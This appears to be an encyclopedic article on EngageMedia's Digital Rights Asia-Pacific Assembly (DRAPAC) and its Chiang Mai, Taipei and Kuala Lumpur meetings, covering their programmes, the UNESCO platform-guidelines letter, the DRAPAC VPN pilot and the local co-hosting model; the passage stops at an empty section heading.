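# EngageMedia's Digital Rights Asia-Pacific Assembly (DRAPAC): its four meetings, their agendas and their results

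## From small camps to the first assembly in Chiang Mai, 2017 to 2023

EngageMedia, a non-profit organisation, convenes the Digital Rights Asia-Pacific Assembly (DRAPAC), a regional meeting of activists, journalists, technologists, lawyers and artists who work on human rights and the internet. The assembly has met four times: in Chiang Mai, Thailand, from 22 to 26 May 2023 (DRAPAC23), in Taipei on 18 and 19 August 2024, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 and 27 August 2025, and in Manila from 8 to 10 June 2026. The Taipei and Kuala Lumpur dates come from EngageMedia's *Announcing DRAPAC25 Kuala Lumpur* (2025), and the Manila dates from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups that includes EngageMedia.

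In Global Voices' *EngageMedia*, the organization describes itself as a nonprofit that promotes digital rights, open and secure technology, and documentaries on social issues. It also runs Cinemata, a video site for such films, which explains why a conference on internet policy had its own film festival.

"Digital rights" has no agreed definition. In EngageMedia's *Day 1 Keynote Panel* (2023), a transcript from one of the forums that led up to Chiang Mai, Helani Galpaya of the think tank LIRNEasia offered the working definition "human rights as applied to online space". Galpaya took the list of rights from the two main United Nations covenants. The covenant on civil and political rights gets most of the discussion because it covers privacy, but Galpaya thought the one on economic, social and cultural rights mattered as much. As evidence, Galpaya cited India in 2021, when the pandemic had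 disrupted schools. Among households with school-age children, 31% of those with an internet connection received some form of education, compared with 8% of those without. On this view, an internet connection is a precondition for the other rights, so a conference on digital rights has to address rural internet access as well as censorship.

### Camps and forums

The assembly had one large predecessor and two small ones. In March 2015 EngageMedia, the campaign group Access and the Philippine Foundation for Media Alternatives organised RightsCon Southeast Asia in Manila, a two-day conference with over 600 participants, according to Citizen Lab's *EngageMedia and partners organize RightsCon Southeast Asia*. That September EngageMedia met with SAFEnet, then an Indonesian advocacy group, to review a draft privacy law that would have let the authorities tap conversations without a court order.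 The Foundation for Media Alternatives and SAFEnet helped to steer DRAPAC23 eight years later.

EngageMedia then held much smaller events. APC reported that 105 journalists, artists, technologists, researchers and film-makers met in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in October 2017 for Coconet, a "digital rights camp". The name refers to the coconut palm and abbreviates "Connecting Communities and Networks". In 2019, about 120 people attended a second camp, held over five days at a nature reserve in Antipolo, in the Philippines, with sessions in gazebos and on the grass. The topics already included artificial intelligence, along with online gender-based violence, digital safety and activist burn-out, according to EngageMedia's *Coconet II*.

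Both camps used the open space method, in which the organisers supply a theme, a place and a time, and the participants set the agenda by forming discussions around whatever they want to work on. The method suits a hundred people living together for a week. EngageMedia credits it with many results, and its *Coconet* lists more than 30 collaborations after the first camp and over 20 campaigns and projects from the second. *Coconet* does not define a collaboration, so a podcast and a regional emergency network could each count as one.

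The pandemic stopped the camps. When travel resumed, EngageMedia built up to a bigger event, starting with four country forums in Bangkok, Manila, Phnom Penh and Jakarta between 29 October and 25 November 2022. Participants again set the agenda, according to EngageMedia's *Digital Rights Country Forums* (2022). Their concerns were often local. In Phnom Penh, EngageMedia reported, participants worried about Cambodia's planned national internet gateway and a proposed cybercrime law, and asked for civil society to help draft the law.

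A regional forum followed from 12 to 14 January 2023. EngageMedia's *Asia-Pacific Digital Rights Forum* lists twelve breakout sessions over two online days, on subjects from hate speech to gig work. On the third day, over 100 people met in Bangkok, Dhaka, Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur and Manila, and the five groups joined a video call at the end. Surveillance, censorship and hate speech came up repeatedly, according to EngageMedia's *Day 3 of the Asia-Pacific Digital Rights Forum* (2023). Although EngageMedia exists partly to promote open-source technology, it ran the online sessions on Zoom because the open-source alternatives had too many limitations, according to its *From Forum to Festival* (2023). The same article names the funders at that stage as Sida (the Swedish government's aid agency), the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, and APC.

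Red Tani, EngageMedia's programme and advocacy director, told APC that many speakers at these forums either spoke again in January or recommended others, and that the organisers drew on the same pool for DRAPAC23 in Chiang Mai. This is a sensible way to build trust in a field where an infiltrator can get people arrested, but it also means that the organisers started with people whom EngageMedia and its partners already knew.

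### Who came to Chiang Mai

EngageMedia first planned a "Festival" for over 300 people. By the time it chose the name DRAPAC23 Assembly, it expected about 350 people a day, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Over the five days, 544 people from 35 countries came, about 510 of them based in the Asia-Pacific. These attendance figures come from EngageMedia's *DRAPAC23 Assembly*, which gives no method for the count and includes the organisation's own staff in the regional total.

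Entry was free, but travel was not included. The assembly supported 124 of the participants as fellows, whom EngageMedia chose from marginalised and underrepresented groups in 20 countries. By its figures, 44.3% identified as female, 46% as male and 9.7% as gender-diverse. All participants had to pass peer-to-peer verification before they could see the full programme.

The headline number of 161 sessions needs unpacking, because it covers everything that happened in a room:

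| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Panels and talks | 49 |
| Workshops | 30 |
| Roundtables and focus groups | 30 |
| Film screenings | 28 |
| Cross-type sessions | 9 |
| Art exhibits | 8 |
| Parallel events | 4 |
| Evening cultural and networking events | 3 |

Panels, workshops and roundtables make up 109 of these. That is still a large programme for five days, with up to ten events running at once in university halls and hotels, some of them kilometres apart. Tani said the organisers had feared complaints about the distances, but that some participants used the shuttle rides to get to know each other.

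At this size open space no longer worked as it had at the camps. EngageMedia put out a call for session proposals and told applicants whether they had succeeded. Its partner in shaping the agenda was a steering committee of twelve organisations:

- ARTICLE 19, APC and the Global Network Initiative, which all work internationally. The Global Network Initiative also has technology companies among its members.
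- EngageMedia itself and SAFEnet, which work across borders in the region.
- The Foundation for Media Alternatives (Philippines), Media Matters for Democracy (Pakistan), the Myanmar Internet Project, the Open Culture Foundation (Taiwan), Sinar Project (Malaysia) and OPTF (Australia), which develops privacy software.
- The School of Public Policy at Chiang Mai University, the host.

Participants could also join online "huddles" beforehand to help write the event's policies. It is less clear how the committee and EngageMedia chose between competing proposals. Since 2025, EngageMedia has also shared the planning with local co-hosts.

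### What they talked about

In *Time for reflection on lock-ins, lockdowns, and shutdowns*, EngageMedia's executive director, Phet Sayo, invited participants to "make sense" of network shutdowns, laws of control, mass surveillance, hate speech, data justice, the adoption of AI and "what seems to be the inevitable rise of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most intellectual work.

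The programme, EngageMedia's *Schedule*, followed most of that list closely. Three sessions had internet shutdowns in their titles. In one, Digitally Right from Bangladesh and The Bachchao Project from India presented research with the media organisation Internews on what civil society needs to prepare for a shutdown and fight it in court. Sinar Project presented findings on internet censorship in eight countries and territories, and held a separate workshop on compiling the lists of websites that censorship monitoring depends on. EngageMedia's *DRAPAC23 Assembly Day 2 Public Sessions* (2023) also describes a session on bans on virtual private networks, which people use to get round blocks.

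The security group Interlab examined state-funded Android spyware aimed at human rights activists in East Asia. OPTF argued that the decline of cash exposes protesters to financial tracking, using Hong Kong as its example. According to EngageMedia's *DRAPAC23 Assembly Day 1 Public Sessions*, Open Net Korea, SAFEnet and the Foundation for Media Alternatives discussed how to help internet companies resist takedown orders in Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia, and how to get social media companies to remove more of the abuse that trolls direct at vulnerable groups. These aims are compatible but hard to write into a regulation, and the same difficulty came up again in the dispute over UNESCO.

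Myanmar was a theme throughout the week. The military had seized power in 2021, cut internet access and taken control of the telecoms network. Seven events had Myanmar or the coup in the title, including panels on community networks and on radio stations that started after the coup, and many sessions had Burmese interpretation. In *A South American account of the 2023 Digital Rights Asia-Pacific Assembly* (2023), written for Whose Knowledge?, a campaign to get marginalised communities' knowledge online, a South American participant called solidarity with Myanmar the event's "leitmotif". The writer also saw more women taking part than at any other digital rights conference they had attended, and many sessions on gender. Other sessions dealt with data justice, which asks who gains and who loses when institutions collect and use data about people. Shmyla Khan of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation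 and Shyam Krishna of the Alan Turing Institute described data mining as an extractive, neocolonial practice.

AI was a small part of the program, with four sessions addressing it in their titles: a workshop on making sense of algorithms, a roundtable on emerging technologies and civic space, another on language models and disinformation in South Asian media, and a session on governance. In the governance session, Jun-E Tan of Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute and Arthit Suriyawongkul of Trinity College Dublin argued that most discussion of AI governance concentrates on harms to individuals, such as lost privacy, and leaves out harms to democracy, culture and equality, which may need different mechanisms. No session title mentioned AGI. Participants mostly did not take up that part of Sayo's invitation, perhaps because they had spent two years dealing with shutdowns and arrests.

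The Whose Knowledge? writer loved the event, so the complaints in that account carry some weight. The writer felt that panels by representatives of the US Department of Homeland Security were out of step with the rest of the event. The writer also complained that some NGOs presented reports in their sessions when they could have started a conversation, and that in a few panels a privileged Western speaker lectured the audience about the region's own problems.

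The first complaint can be checked against EngageMedia's *DRAPAC23 Assembly Day 4 Public Sessions* (2023), which lists two panels by the US embassy in Bangkok and the consulate in Chiang Mai, one on children's safety online and the other on scams and intellectual property. Both were in the main auditorium. The first ran at the same time as SAFEnet's roundtable on repression in West Papua, which was in an exhibition hall. Law enforcement agents have useful things to teach about online child abuse, but the assembly vetted its participants because so many of them had reason to fear the police. Nobody seems to have explained publicly how the panels fitted in.

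### The Statement of Solidarity

The assembly's formal product was a Statement of Solidarity. The steering committee worked on a first draft, participants commented on it in Chiang Mai, and EngageMedia published the final statement on 28 June 2023 in *DRAPAC23 participants issue solidarity statement for greater protection of rights*. The signatories ask for the internet "to be governed as a public good", for the protection of all human rights online and offline, and for policies that put people before profit and politics. They want everyone affected by these policies to be involved in making them. They promise to work together across the region and urge companies and states to join them.

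The text's weakness is that it is so general that few people would refuse to sign it. It names no government, company or law and sets no deadlines, so nobody could later check whether a government had complied. It also doesn't mention shutdowns, surveillance, AI or Myanmar by name. There may be good reasons for some of these omissions, since people who have to go home to an authoritarian state can sign a general text more safely than a specific one.

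The published lists of signatories differ. EngageMedia wrote "over 100" and printed a list of 77 organisations and 46 individuals, 123 in all. APC's copy lists 65 organisations and 44 individuals. It omits EngageMedia itself, so it is probably an earlier version. The Global Network Initiative, which sat on the steering committee, is on neither list.

### The letter to UNESCO

A second text from Chiang Mai was aimed at UNESCO's draft global guidelines for regulating digital platforms. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had begun work on the guidelines in September 2022, and states could use them as a model for their own rules. The draft called for an independent regulator in each country to assess how platforms moderate and curate content.

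A DRAPAC23 panel discussed the draft with a UNESCO representative present. van der Vaeren (2023), in *UNESCO platform regulation guidelines*, reported that speakers from the region were unanimous in their concern because the guidelines presuppose a fair regulatory system and just courts, and many countries in South and Southeast Asia have neither. European governments that regulate platforms already have privacy laws and safeguards for a plural media. Without these protections, the same rules become another tool for silencing dissent. Galpaya had made a similar argument about "fake news" laws in January, saying that a law that works in a democracy with checks and balances is enforced selectively elsewhere, against critics and minorities.

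On 31 May, five days after the assembly closed, participants and their allies sent UNESCO a letter, Manushya Foundation's *Joint Letter* (2023), warning that the guidelines would "rubber stamp" local over-regulation, embolden regulators who lack independence, and give companies cover for complying with illegitimate government requests. They asked UNESCO to pause its timeline and undertake an independent assessment of the guidelines' effect on human rights that included the views of civil society in authoritarian countries.

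The letter gathered signatures for some days. Open Net (2023) published it with "about 40" groups, and the Foundation for Media Alternatives counted 45. *Grassroots consultation critical in formulating UNESCO tech platform guidelines* (Ancla, 2023) reported 48, which matches Manushya's list if the two organisations listed under two countries are each counted once. Ancla described the petitioners as DRAPAC attendees, but Open Net's wording, "mainly the participants", is safer because the later signatories include global groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

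UNESCO did not pause, and by July it had released a third draft. ARTICLE 19 (2023) wrote that the risks remained, noted that civil society across the Asia-Pacific shared its concerns, and recommended that UNESCO turn the guidelines into a set of broad principles. The Southeast Asian Collaborative Policy Network, which included SAFEnet and the Foundation for Media Alternatives, took a harder line. Its *UNESCO proposal hurts democracy and the internet by encouraging administrative online censorship* (2023) demanded that UNESCO stop writing guidelines for governments altogether and write them for platforms.

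The letter failed on both of its demands. UNESCO finished the guidelines, and there is no sign that it commissioned the impact assessment. In the foreword UNESCO counted over 10,000 comments from its consultations and still proposed "the establishment of independent regulators", the element that the letter's signatories had feared most. It did change the title, from guidelines for "regulating" platforms to guidelines for their "governance". UNESCO had also responded to earlier criticism, and ARTICLE 19 had credited the second draft with stronger language on human rights and more on transparency. Those improvements came before the letter, so they cannot be credited to DRAPAC23.

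UNESCO later brought the guidelines to the region through toolkits for policymakers and civil society in South Asia, described in Digital Watch's *UNESCO initiative drives new digital platform governance frameworks in South Asia*, and a joint forum in Bangkok with ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. ASEAN then drafted its own platform guidelines, with no public text and little time for comment. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Recommendations on the Proposed ASEAN Guidelines* cited UNESCO's guidelines as the standard of open consultation that ASEAN should meet. The Global Network Initiative had not signed the 2023 letter, so it was not reversing its position. Its use of the guidelines suggests that critics as well as censors can use the finished text, which the letter's signatories had not allowed for. Their main fear, that governments would cite UNESCO to justify tighter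 control, concerns national laws and will take longer to judge.

### The network that was meant to follow

One of EngageMedia's main objectives in Chiang Mai was to launch a permanent DRAPAC Network. Tani spoke of writing its charter and codes of conduct with the members. Vino Lucero, who led the event, told Ancla that advocates in the region needed to "consolidate, strategize and show a united front". A plenary introduced the idea on 23 May, and the organisers added a second session on 25 May to develop it.

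At that second session, 91% of participants agreed that they wanted to be part of the network, according to the outcomes report that APC quotes. The report added that "teasing out exactly what this means in practice will take more time". The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks because APC's quotation does not give the number of participants, they had chosen to attend a session about founding a network, and agreeing did not commit them to anything.

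The network was then seldom mentioned. EngageMedia staff, writing for APC about podcasts recorded at the assembly, said that guests had made contact with "other DRAPAC Network members", which seems to mean the people who had been in Chiang Mai. By the end of 2024, after a smaller second assembly, the plans no longer included the network's name. *DRAPAC24 Public Report* (Pacia, 2024) invited readers to help with the next assembly, request access to a virtual private network for human rights defenders, and join a series of webinars, but it did not mention a charter or members.

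The webinars lasted, and EngageMedia's *DRAPAC Series* lists 17 of them. The first, on AI adoption and governance, featured Anindya Chaudhuri of Canada's International Development Research Centre and brought back Jun-E Tan, who had written a report with EngageMedia on AI governance in Southeast Asia in 2021. Later ones covered censorship in Tibet, India's data protection act, the safety of Myanmar's women journalists in exile, and digital labour in the Philippines. Many of the early speakers had been in Chiang Mai. A webinar series is an inexpensive way to keep people in touch, but they cannot use it to make decisions or run campaigns, which is what Lucero had wanted a network for.

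The outcomes report also listed seven collaborations that began at the assembly. Three were still intentions when EngageMedia published the report in July 2023: an action plan to align digital safety work across South and Southeast Asia, a mutual support network for digital security trainers, and a possible project between Tech Tales Youth and South Korean film-makers. The other four were under way, including the UNESCO campaign, which its organisers carried on to the Stockholm Internet Forum and RightsCon through a private chat group. The remaining three were EngageMedia's own projects: research on the politics of fact-checking, support for three independent media organisations in Thailand, and work with the research group Citizen Lab on detecting spyware such as Pegasus.

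Apart from the UNESCO campaign, these are hard to trace further. Pacia's report on the next assembly mentions none of the seven. The trainers' network has a longer history than the list shows. At the second Coconet camp in 2019, participants planned a regional rapid response network for digital threats. In Chiang Mai four years later, digital safety trainers met to identify what they needed from one another. The Philippine legal aid group IDEALS also held a roundtable there on setting up a referral system between digital security helpdesks and pro bono lawyers across the region.

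## The Taipei assembly of August 2024

The second of the four assemblies, DRAPAC24, met in Taipei on 18 and 19 August 2024. The organisers planned a small meeting, and in EngageMedia's *Announcing DRAPAC24 in Taipei, August 2024* (2024) they expected just over 100 people. The previous assembly, in Chiang Mai, had lasted five days and drawn 544. According to Pacia, 287 people from 150 organisations came to Taipei. That figure includes only people who registered and attended in person, not those who followed by video.

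### Two days before the policy forum

DRAPAC24 took its dates and venue from the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum (APrIGF), a yearly meeting of governments, companies, engineers and civil society that opened on 20 August in the same convention centre, at National Taiwan University Hospital. DRAPAC24 was one of the forum's official side events, according to EngageMedia's *Registrations now open for DRAPAC24* (2024). EngageMedia said it paired the meetings because their themes complemented each other. Saving money was probably another reason, since participants could attend both with one flight. APrIGF received 586 applications for its travel fellowships and chose 32 people in the first round (APrIGF, 2025), so many people in the region evidently wanted to come but needed funding.

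APC (2024), whose members attended both events, sought "policy engagement at the APrIGF and movement building at DRAPAC24". At DRAPAC24, its members mostly showed their work to each other. Media Matters for Democracy from Pakistan presented Facter, an investigation tool for newsrooms, and SFLC.in from India presented its tracker of online censorship. At APrIGF, APC wanted to influence the synthesis document, which sums up the forum's discussions, and its members shared panels with officials. On one panel, *Infrastructures of repression* (APrIGF, 2024), speakers from the Thai Netizen Network and Digital Rights Nepal and Helani Galpaya of LIRNEasia joined an acting deputy director of Taiwan's cybersecurity administration.

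The policy audience did attend APrIGF. *網際網路事務或研討活動推動計畫* (丁, 李 and colleagues, 2024), a report for Taiwan's digital ministry, counted 671 people there in person, including officials from nine countries, and listed Google, Meta, Microsoft and LINE among the companies. It is harder to tell whether two days of preparation made civil society more persuasive. *FMA attends DRAPAC, APrIGF; applauds expansion of digital rights movement in Asia-Pacific*, by the Philippine group Foundation for Media Alternatives (2024), described a session on international lobbying at one of the two events. Participants agreed that the movement had become more diverse over the years, and complained that policies and reforms barely acknowledged what it said.

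EngageMedia worked in Taipei with the Taiwan Network Information Center (TWNIC), which manages the .tw domain and distributes internet addresses in Taiwan. TWNIC also co-hosted APrIGF with the digital ministry and the Taiwan Internet Governance Forum. Sweden, Internews and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported the assembly. Sweden had also helped to fund the run-up to the Chiang Mai assembly.

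Taiwan's digital minister said that hosting APrIGF could extend Taiwan's "digital diplomacy" and make it more visible abroad, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). Rights groups had therefore attached their assembly to a forum that the government was using for diplomacy, but two of the sessions described below still addressed the government's own record.

### Thirty-four sessions out of 150 proposals

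EngageMedia set three themes in advance, each with a list of questions:

- Regional solution-making: which problems do the region's countries share, where do they differ, and which regional bodies should civil society approach together?
- Young people: what do they want from the governance of technology, and how can they work with established groups?
- Open technology: which open and secure tools protect human rights defenders from censorship and surveillance, and why do so few people use the tools that exist?

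It then invited proposals under the slogan "ctrl + alt + shift", which stood for regaining control from big tech and the state, finding alternatives in advocacy, and shifting the movement towards more open decision-making. A programme committee, whose members the announcement does not name, accepted 34 of the more than 150 proposals. EngageMedia's *DRAPAC24* (2024) lists the titles, and the table below groups them by subject, counting each title once.

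| Subject | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Internet shutdowns and censorship | 5 |
| Digital security, including open-source and self-hosted tools | 5 |
| Technical standards and infrastructure | 4 |
| AI and deepfakes | 3 |
| Gender-based violence online | 3 |
| Young people | 3 |
| Regional and national movements | 3 |
| Surveillance and government data | 2 |
| Platforms and disinformation | 2 |
| Other | 4 |

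The four sessions in the last row covered translation, healing for human rights defenders, satellite images of abuses in Myanmar, and Pride. The counts are approximate because some titles fit two groups. A session on AI policy and personal data could also go under government data, and one on deepfakes under disinformation. The list also leaves out part of the final programme. APC's schedule includes "the internet shutdown game" and a closing plenary, and APNIC's *Event Wrap* (2024) confirms that staff of APNIC, the region's registry of internet addresses, joined sessions on games about shutdowns, disinformation and gender-based violence.

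Even so, the list shows what the committee favoured. Almost a third of the sessions were about keeping the internet open and keeping activists safe. Three were about AI, which is a larger share than in Chiang Mai, where four titles in a programme of 161 events addressed it, but still not many for 2024. The four sessions on standards and infrastructure are the most unusual. Engineers in standards bodies decide how networks and devices work, usually with few rights groups present, and two of the sessions were about how civil society could take part. These subjects also suited an audience about to spend the week with the technical community.

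The youth theme is a little stronger than the table suggests, since four titles mention youth or young people and one of them is in the movements row. When the organisers awarded travel fellowships, they also favoured speakers in youth sessions, people from marginalised groups and people speaking at a regional event for the first time. Ayel del Valle of Amnesty International, a participant from the Philippines, still hoped that future organisers would be more intentional about involving young people and stop "turning them into mini-adults".

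### What the sessions were about

One session dealt with government "super-apps", which combine many public services in a single app and which many Asian governments are now building. These apps are convenient, but because one login connects a person's dealings with different agencies, an official or a hacker who gets into the system can see far more than any single agency used to hold. Access Now hosted the discussion, and Raman Jit Singh Chima, its Asia Pacific policy director, led it. Access Now's *DRAPAC and APrIGF 2024* (2024) gives the Philippines' eGov PH app and Taiwan's management of the pandemic as examples.

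Another session covered how people could regain control of data their government already holds, through freedom of information requests, court cases and new laws. Its two main cases were from Taiwan. In one, the authorities had permitted "secondary use" of the National Health Insurance Database, which means using patients' records for purposes other than the one they were collected for. The other was a leak of household registration data that affected nearly the whole population. The cases call for different remedies, because better security might have stopped the leak but would not help a patient who objects to a use the government allows.

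Both sessions began at 10:30 on the second morning, in different rooms. They were the only accepted sessions mainly about surveillance and government data, so anyone who worked on the subject had to miss one.

Sinar Project, the Malaysian group that had presented censorship findings in Chiang Mai, had a session on its Internet Monitoring Action Project (iMAP), which works with national partners in ten countries and territories, from India to Timor-Leste. The partners maintain lists of websites worth testing, and software from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) checks from inside each country whether those sites load. iMAP then collects and analyses the results. These give activists evidence that a government or an internet provider cannot easily dismiss as rumour, but a blocked site missing from the lists may go unnoticed.

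iMAP is one of the few projects on the programme whose progress can be followed from one assembly to the next. Sinar Project had covered eight countries and territories in Chiang Mai. Two months after Taipei it published reports on nine, everywhere in the project except Timor-Leste, according to OONI's *iMAP 2024* (2024). The measurements ran from July 2023 to June 2024, so they were complete before the assembly opened. DRAPAC gave the project an audience and perhaps some partners, but the work was already going on without it.

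The session on AI policy was about whether new national AI plans were compatible with laws on personal data. *Beyond the Hype* (Chandana, Zaman and Rosadi, 2024), an EngageMedia draft report dated September 2024, addressed the same question, though EngageMedia did not present it as a product of the session. The report examined Indonesia, the Philippines, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka, and found that AI strains the principles on which most data laws rest. For example, a law may require organisations to state a purpose for collecting personal data and to use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one, whereas developers of AI systems want large datasets that they can reuse for purposes not yet known.

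Stricter rules do not always help, either. Data minimisation is the privacy principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. But Chandana and colleagues point out that if a company has never recorded people's race or gender, it is nearly impossible to check whether its AI system is biased against some of them.

Their more basic complaint was that data protection laws did too little to restrain governments. Indonesia's 2022 law sets criminal penalties for private offenders but none for state bodies, although a ransomware attack on the national data centre had affected the servers of at least 230 public agencies. In Bangladesh, the government was to appoint the board of the data protection authority that might have to investigate it. The researchers recommended independent authorities and remedies that also apply to the state. Neither measure needs to mention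 AI, but an AI law would probably achieve little without them.

The fifth session considered AI from the perspective of people who appear in the data without having asked to. Geospatial AI finds patterns in maps and satellite images, such as forest loss. Knowledge for Development Foundation's *Leveraging geospatial artificial intelligence for climate action in Asia* (2024) set the aim of using it for climate action "while respecting indigenous knowledge and human rights". Climate action and respect for rights can conflict, since a map that helps a community prove illegal logging may also show outsiders where its resources are. The panel included Kaisanan Ahuan of a youth alliance of Taiwan's Ping-pu Indigenous groups, a planner from the Philippine Cordilleras, and speakers from Bangladesh and Malaysia. Pacia reports that participants stressed afterwards that AI governance should include Indigenous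 peoples. The principle is reasonable but does not specify who may map what.

### An open country with a visa queue

Taipei was in some ways an obvious choice. The organisers of RightsCon, the global digital rights conference, picked it for 2025 and praised Taiwan's free online environment in APrIGF's *Talk of Idea* (2024). Activists could criticise the host government there without much fear. Taiwanese groups were also nearby. The Open Culture Foundation, which had helped to steer DRAPAC23, took part in a side event with Access Now on 20 August. One session on the accepted list asked what was missing from digital rights in Taiwan and how civil society could help.

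EngageMedia wanted participants "particularly in South Asia and Southeast Asia", but Taiwan's visa rules made it difficult for many of them to enter. According to EngageMedia's visa guidance, 13 Asia-Pacific passports allowed entry without a visa. Five were Southeast Asian (Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand) and none was South Asian. Citizens of Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all needed a visa, as did those of Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam. The guidance doesn't list Pakistan or Afghanistan.

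The timetable made the visa problem worse. Session proposals were due on 15 June, and anyone who wanted EngageMedia's help with an electronic visa had to ask by 21 June. EngageMedia did not publish the accepted sessions until 22 July. People who needed a visa therefore had to start the process a month before they knew whether their session was accepted, or wait and apply on their own less than four weeks before the assembly. EngageMedia did not cover the 50 US dollar fee for an electronic visa.

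Attending also carried privacy risks. Because the venue had security cameras, EngageMedia advised participants at high risk of surveillance to wear a face mask and use a pseudonym. But participants could not use a pseudonym on a visa application, and those who asked EngageMedia for help applying to Taiwan's foreign ministry had to send it a scan of their passport.

Pacia does not say how many people were unable to come. Some clearly got through, since participants from Bangladesh and Indonesia describe the event in Pacia's report. OONI (2024) addressed the problem at the start of planning its own partner gathering that year. It wrote a script that ranked possible locations by visa rules, safety, travel cost and flight time for its particular list of participants, and Malaysia ranked first.

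### The survey and what followed

Of the participants who answered EngageMedia's survey, 93% rated the event "excellent" or "very good", 97% would recommend it to their professional network, and 98% would join a similar event again. EngageMedia did not publish the number of respondents. If the same people answered all three questions and the percentages were rounded to the nearest whole number, at least 58 people responded, about a fifth of those who attended in person. The true number could be much higher. Unless everyone responded, the results may overstate satisfaction, because people who enjoyed an event, or whose travel the organiser paid for, may be more willing to fill in its survey.

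The complaints in Pacia's report are more informative. Some respondents found the venue too small and the corridors too narrow to talk in. Sessions ran over, the timetable felt rushed, and several people wanted more time to get to know those they had just met. Others asked for recordings of sessions they had missed. The room plan in the ministry's report supports the complaint about space. The theatre for the closing plenary had 220 seats, 67 fewer than the number of attendees.

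These complaints would be ordinary at a policy conference, but they matter more at an event meant to build a movement, where informal conversations are much of the point. Taipei also lacked the shuttle rides on which people had talked in Chiang Mai, because everything was in one building.

Pacia's report mentions no joint statement like the one from Chiang Mai and has no list of new collaborations. Its evidence of results is mostly personal accounts. Shoeb Abdullah, a Bangladeshi activist who had attended the Chiang Mai assembly as a newcomer, said that friends from that assembly had since helped with advocacy in Bangladesh, and that speaking up was easier the second time. A Filipino participant hoped to set up a youth-led digital rights organisation. These accounts are believable, but EngageMedia chose which ones to publish.

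The most tangible project to carry the assembly's name in 2024 was the DRAPAC VPN, which EngageMedia ran as a pilot with Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press freedom organisation, and the technology group eQualitie. They gave human rights defenders access keys for Outline, software that sends a user's traffic through a private server, and EngageMedia recommended the VPN to everyone travelling to Taipei. By 2025 the Digital Defenders Partnership and SAFEnet had joined, according to the partners' description of a talk for the Internet Governance Forum, the global counterpart of APrIGF. The partners maintain the servers together and use a protocol called Shadowsocks, which makes traffic harder for a censor to block by making it look like ordinary browsing. This shared upkeep by five organisations is closer to the cooperation EngageMedia had wanted from a DRAPAC Network than anything else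 from 2024. In their description of the talk, the partners promised data on usage across the region but gave no number of users.

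## Kuala Lumpur, August 2025: local co-hosts and an attempt to measure results

According to EngageMedia's *DRAPAC25 Public Report*, 531 people from at least 25 countries attended the third assembly, DRAPAC25, in Kuala Lumpur from 26 to 28 August 2025, and another 200 registered to take part remotely. Attendance was higher than in Taipei (287 people) but slightly lower than at the first assembly in Chiang Mai (544), though EngageMedia presents it as growth. Almost 31% of participants were under 30, up from about 20% in Taipei.

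The main programme lasted two days. On the third day, over 100 people attended an Open Tech Camp, where participants ran more than 25 sessions themselves, according to EngageMedia's *Notes from Open Tech Camp Kuala Lumpur 2025*. The format was close to the open space method of the earlier Coconet camps.

EngageMedia counts more than 100 sessions, chosen from over 300 applications, twice as many applications as Taipei received. It is unclear what the total includes. *DRAPAC25 is Around the Corner*, published less than three weeks before the opening, announced plans for "40+ activities", and EngageMedia's later evaluation refers to over 50 parallel sessions. Adding the camp still leaves the count well short of 100, so side events and smaller activities probably make up the rest. Of the 378 people who applied for fellowships, 100 received one.

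### Why Malaysia

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, and EngageMedia wanted civil society to have a say while governments were settling the region's digital rules. In *The Digital Rights in Asia-Pacific Assembly (DRAPAC) 2025*, Access Now noted that ASEAN was developing frameworks on cybersecurity, AI and digital trade. Oxfam convened a consultation on these subjects with Access Now, EngageMedia, the Wikimedia Foundation and the human rights network FORUM-ASIA. All four speakers Access Now listed worked for the organisers, so the session was mainly a chance for civil society to agree on what to tell ASEAN. EngageMedia says that representatives of governments and regional institutions took part in some sessions, but it does not name them, so it is difficult to judge how much the timing helped.

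EngageMedia's Phet Sayo told APC that activists can get further with governments by starting with a less confrontational subject. In Vietnam, where they can't really talk about freedom of expression, they can talk about consumer protection because the government wants to deal with online fraud. Sinar Project and the Internet Society took a similar approach in Kuala Lumpur with a roundtable on using internet measurements to support consumer rights. One risk is that a law against fraud can also give a government new grounds for blocking websites.

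Malaysia probably had practical advantages too, since OONI had ranked it first among possible meeting places. Southeast Asian participation was higher than in Taipei.

### What the co-hosts did

EngageMedia planned the Kuala Lumpur assembly with four Malaysian organisations, which replaced the unnamed programme committee of the Taipei meeting. They were already partners in two projects on free expression and online information run by the East-West Management Institute (EWMI), an American non-profit, according to EWMI's *DRAPAC25*.

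Applications closed in mid-June. The five organisations then selected sessions for relevance, diversity and the representation of marginalised groups, chose the fellows, and prepared the event. Each co-host had its own part:

- Architects of Diversity, a youth-led group that works on racial and religious inclusion, concentrated on logistics. It had never organised a regional event before, and it came away with an interest in the "unconference", a meeting whose participants set the agenda.
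- The Centre for Independent Journalism (CIJ), a feminist media freedom group, helped to shape the sessions and the criteria for fellowships. It credits the work with teaching it to run safe meetings on this scale and with introducing it to partners outside its usual circle.
- INITIATE.MY, which works on preventing violence and extremism, reviewed applications and worked on risk management, programming and event design. It gained visibility, and contacts with activists from more restrictive countries.
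- Sinar Project led technical sessions, including a workshop on how censors inspect internet traffic. In another workshop it collected ideas for a course to help civil society understand technology and its regulation, and it published the curriculum that December, according to Yusof (2025), in *Developing a curriculum for civil society to understand tech*.

The co-hosts' criticisms were polite but useful, and EngageMedia published them along with their thanks. INITIATE.MY wanted co-hosts to have enough funding to contribute on equal terms. The co-hosting model depends on this, because a co-host that cannot pay its staff to attend planning meetings will have little influence over the plan. INITIATE.MY also asked for more gender-focused groups, including those working on sexual orientation and gender identity, and for simpler technical tools.

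In another complaint, about the choice of sessions, one co-host wrote that future assemblies should better balance high-profile speakers with new voices, including young people and first-time presenters. An assembly that hopes to attract officials and companies has reasons to book well-known speakers, so the problem will probably recur. EngageMedia kept the co-host model for Manila.

### Influencing governments and companies

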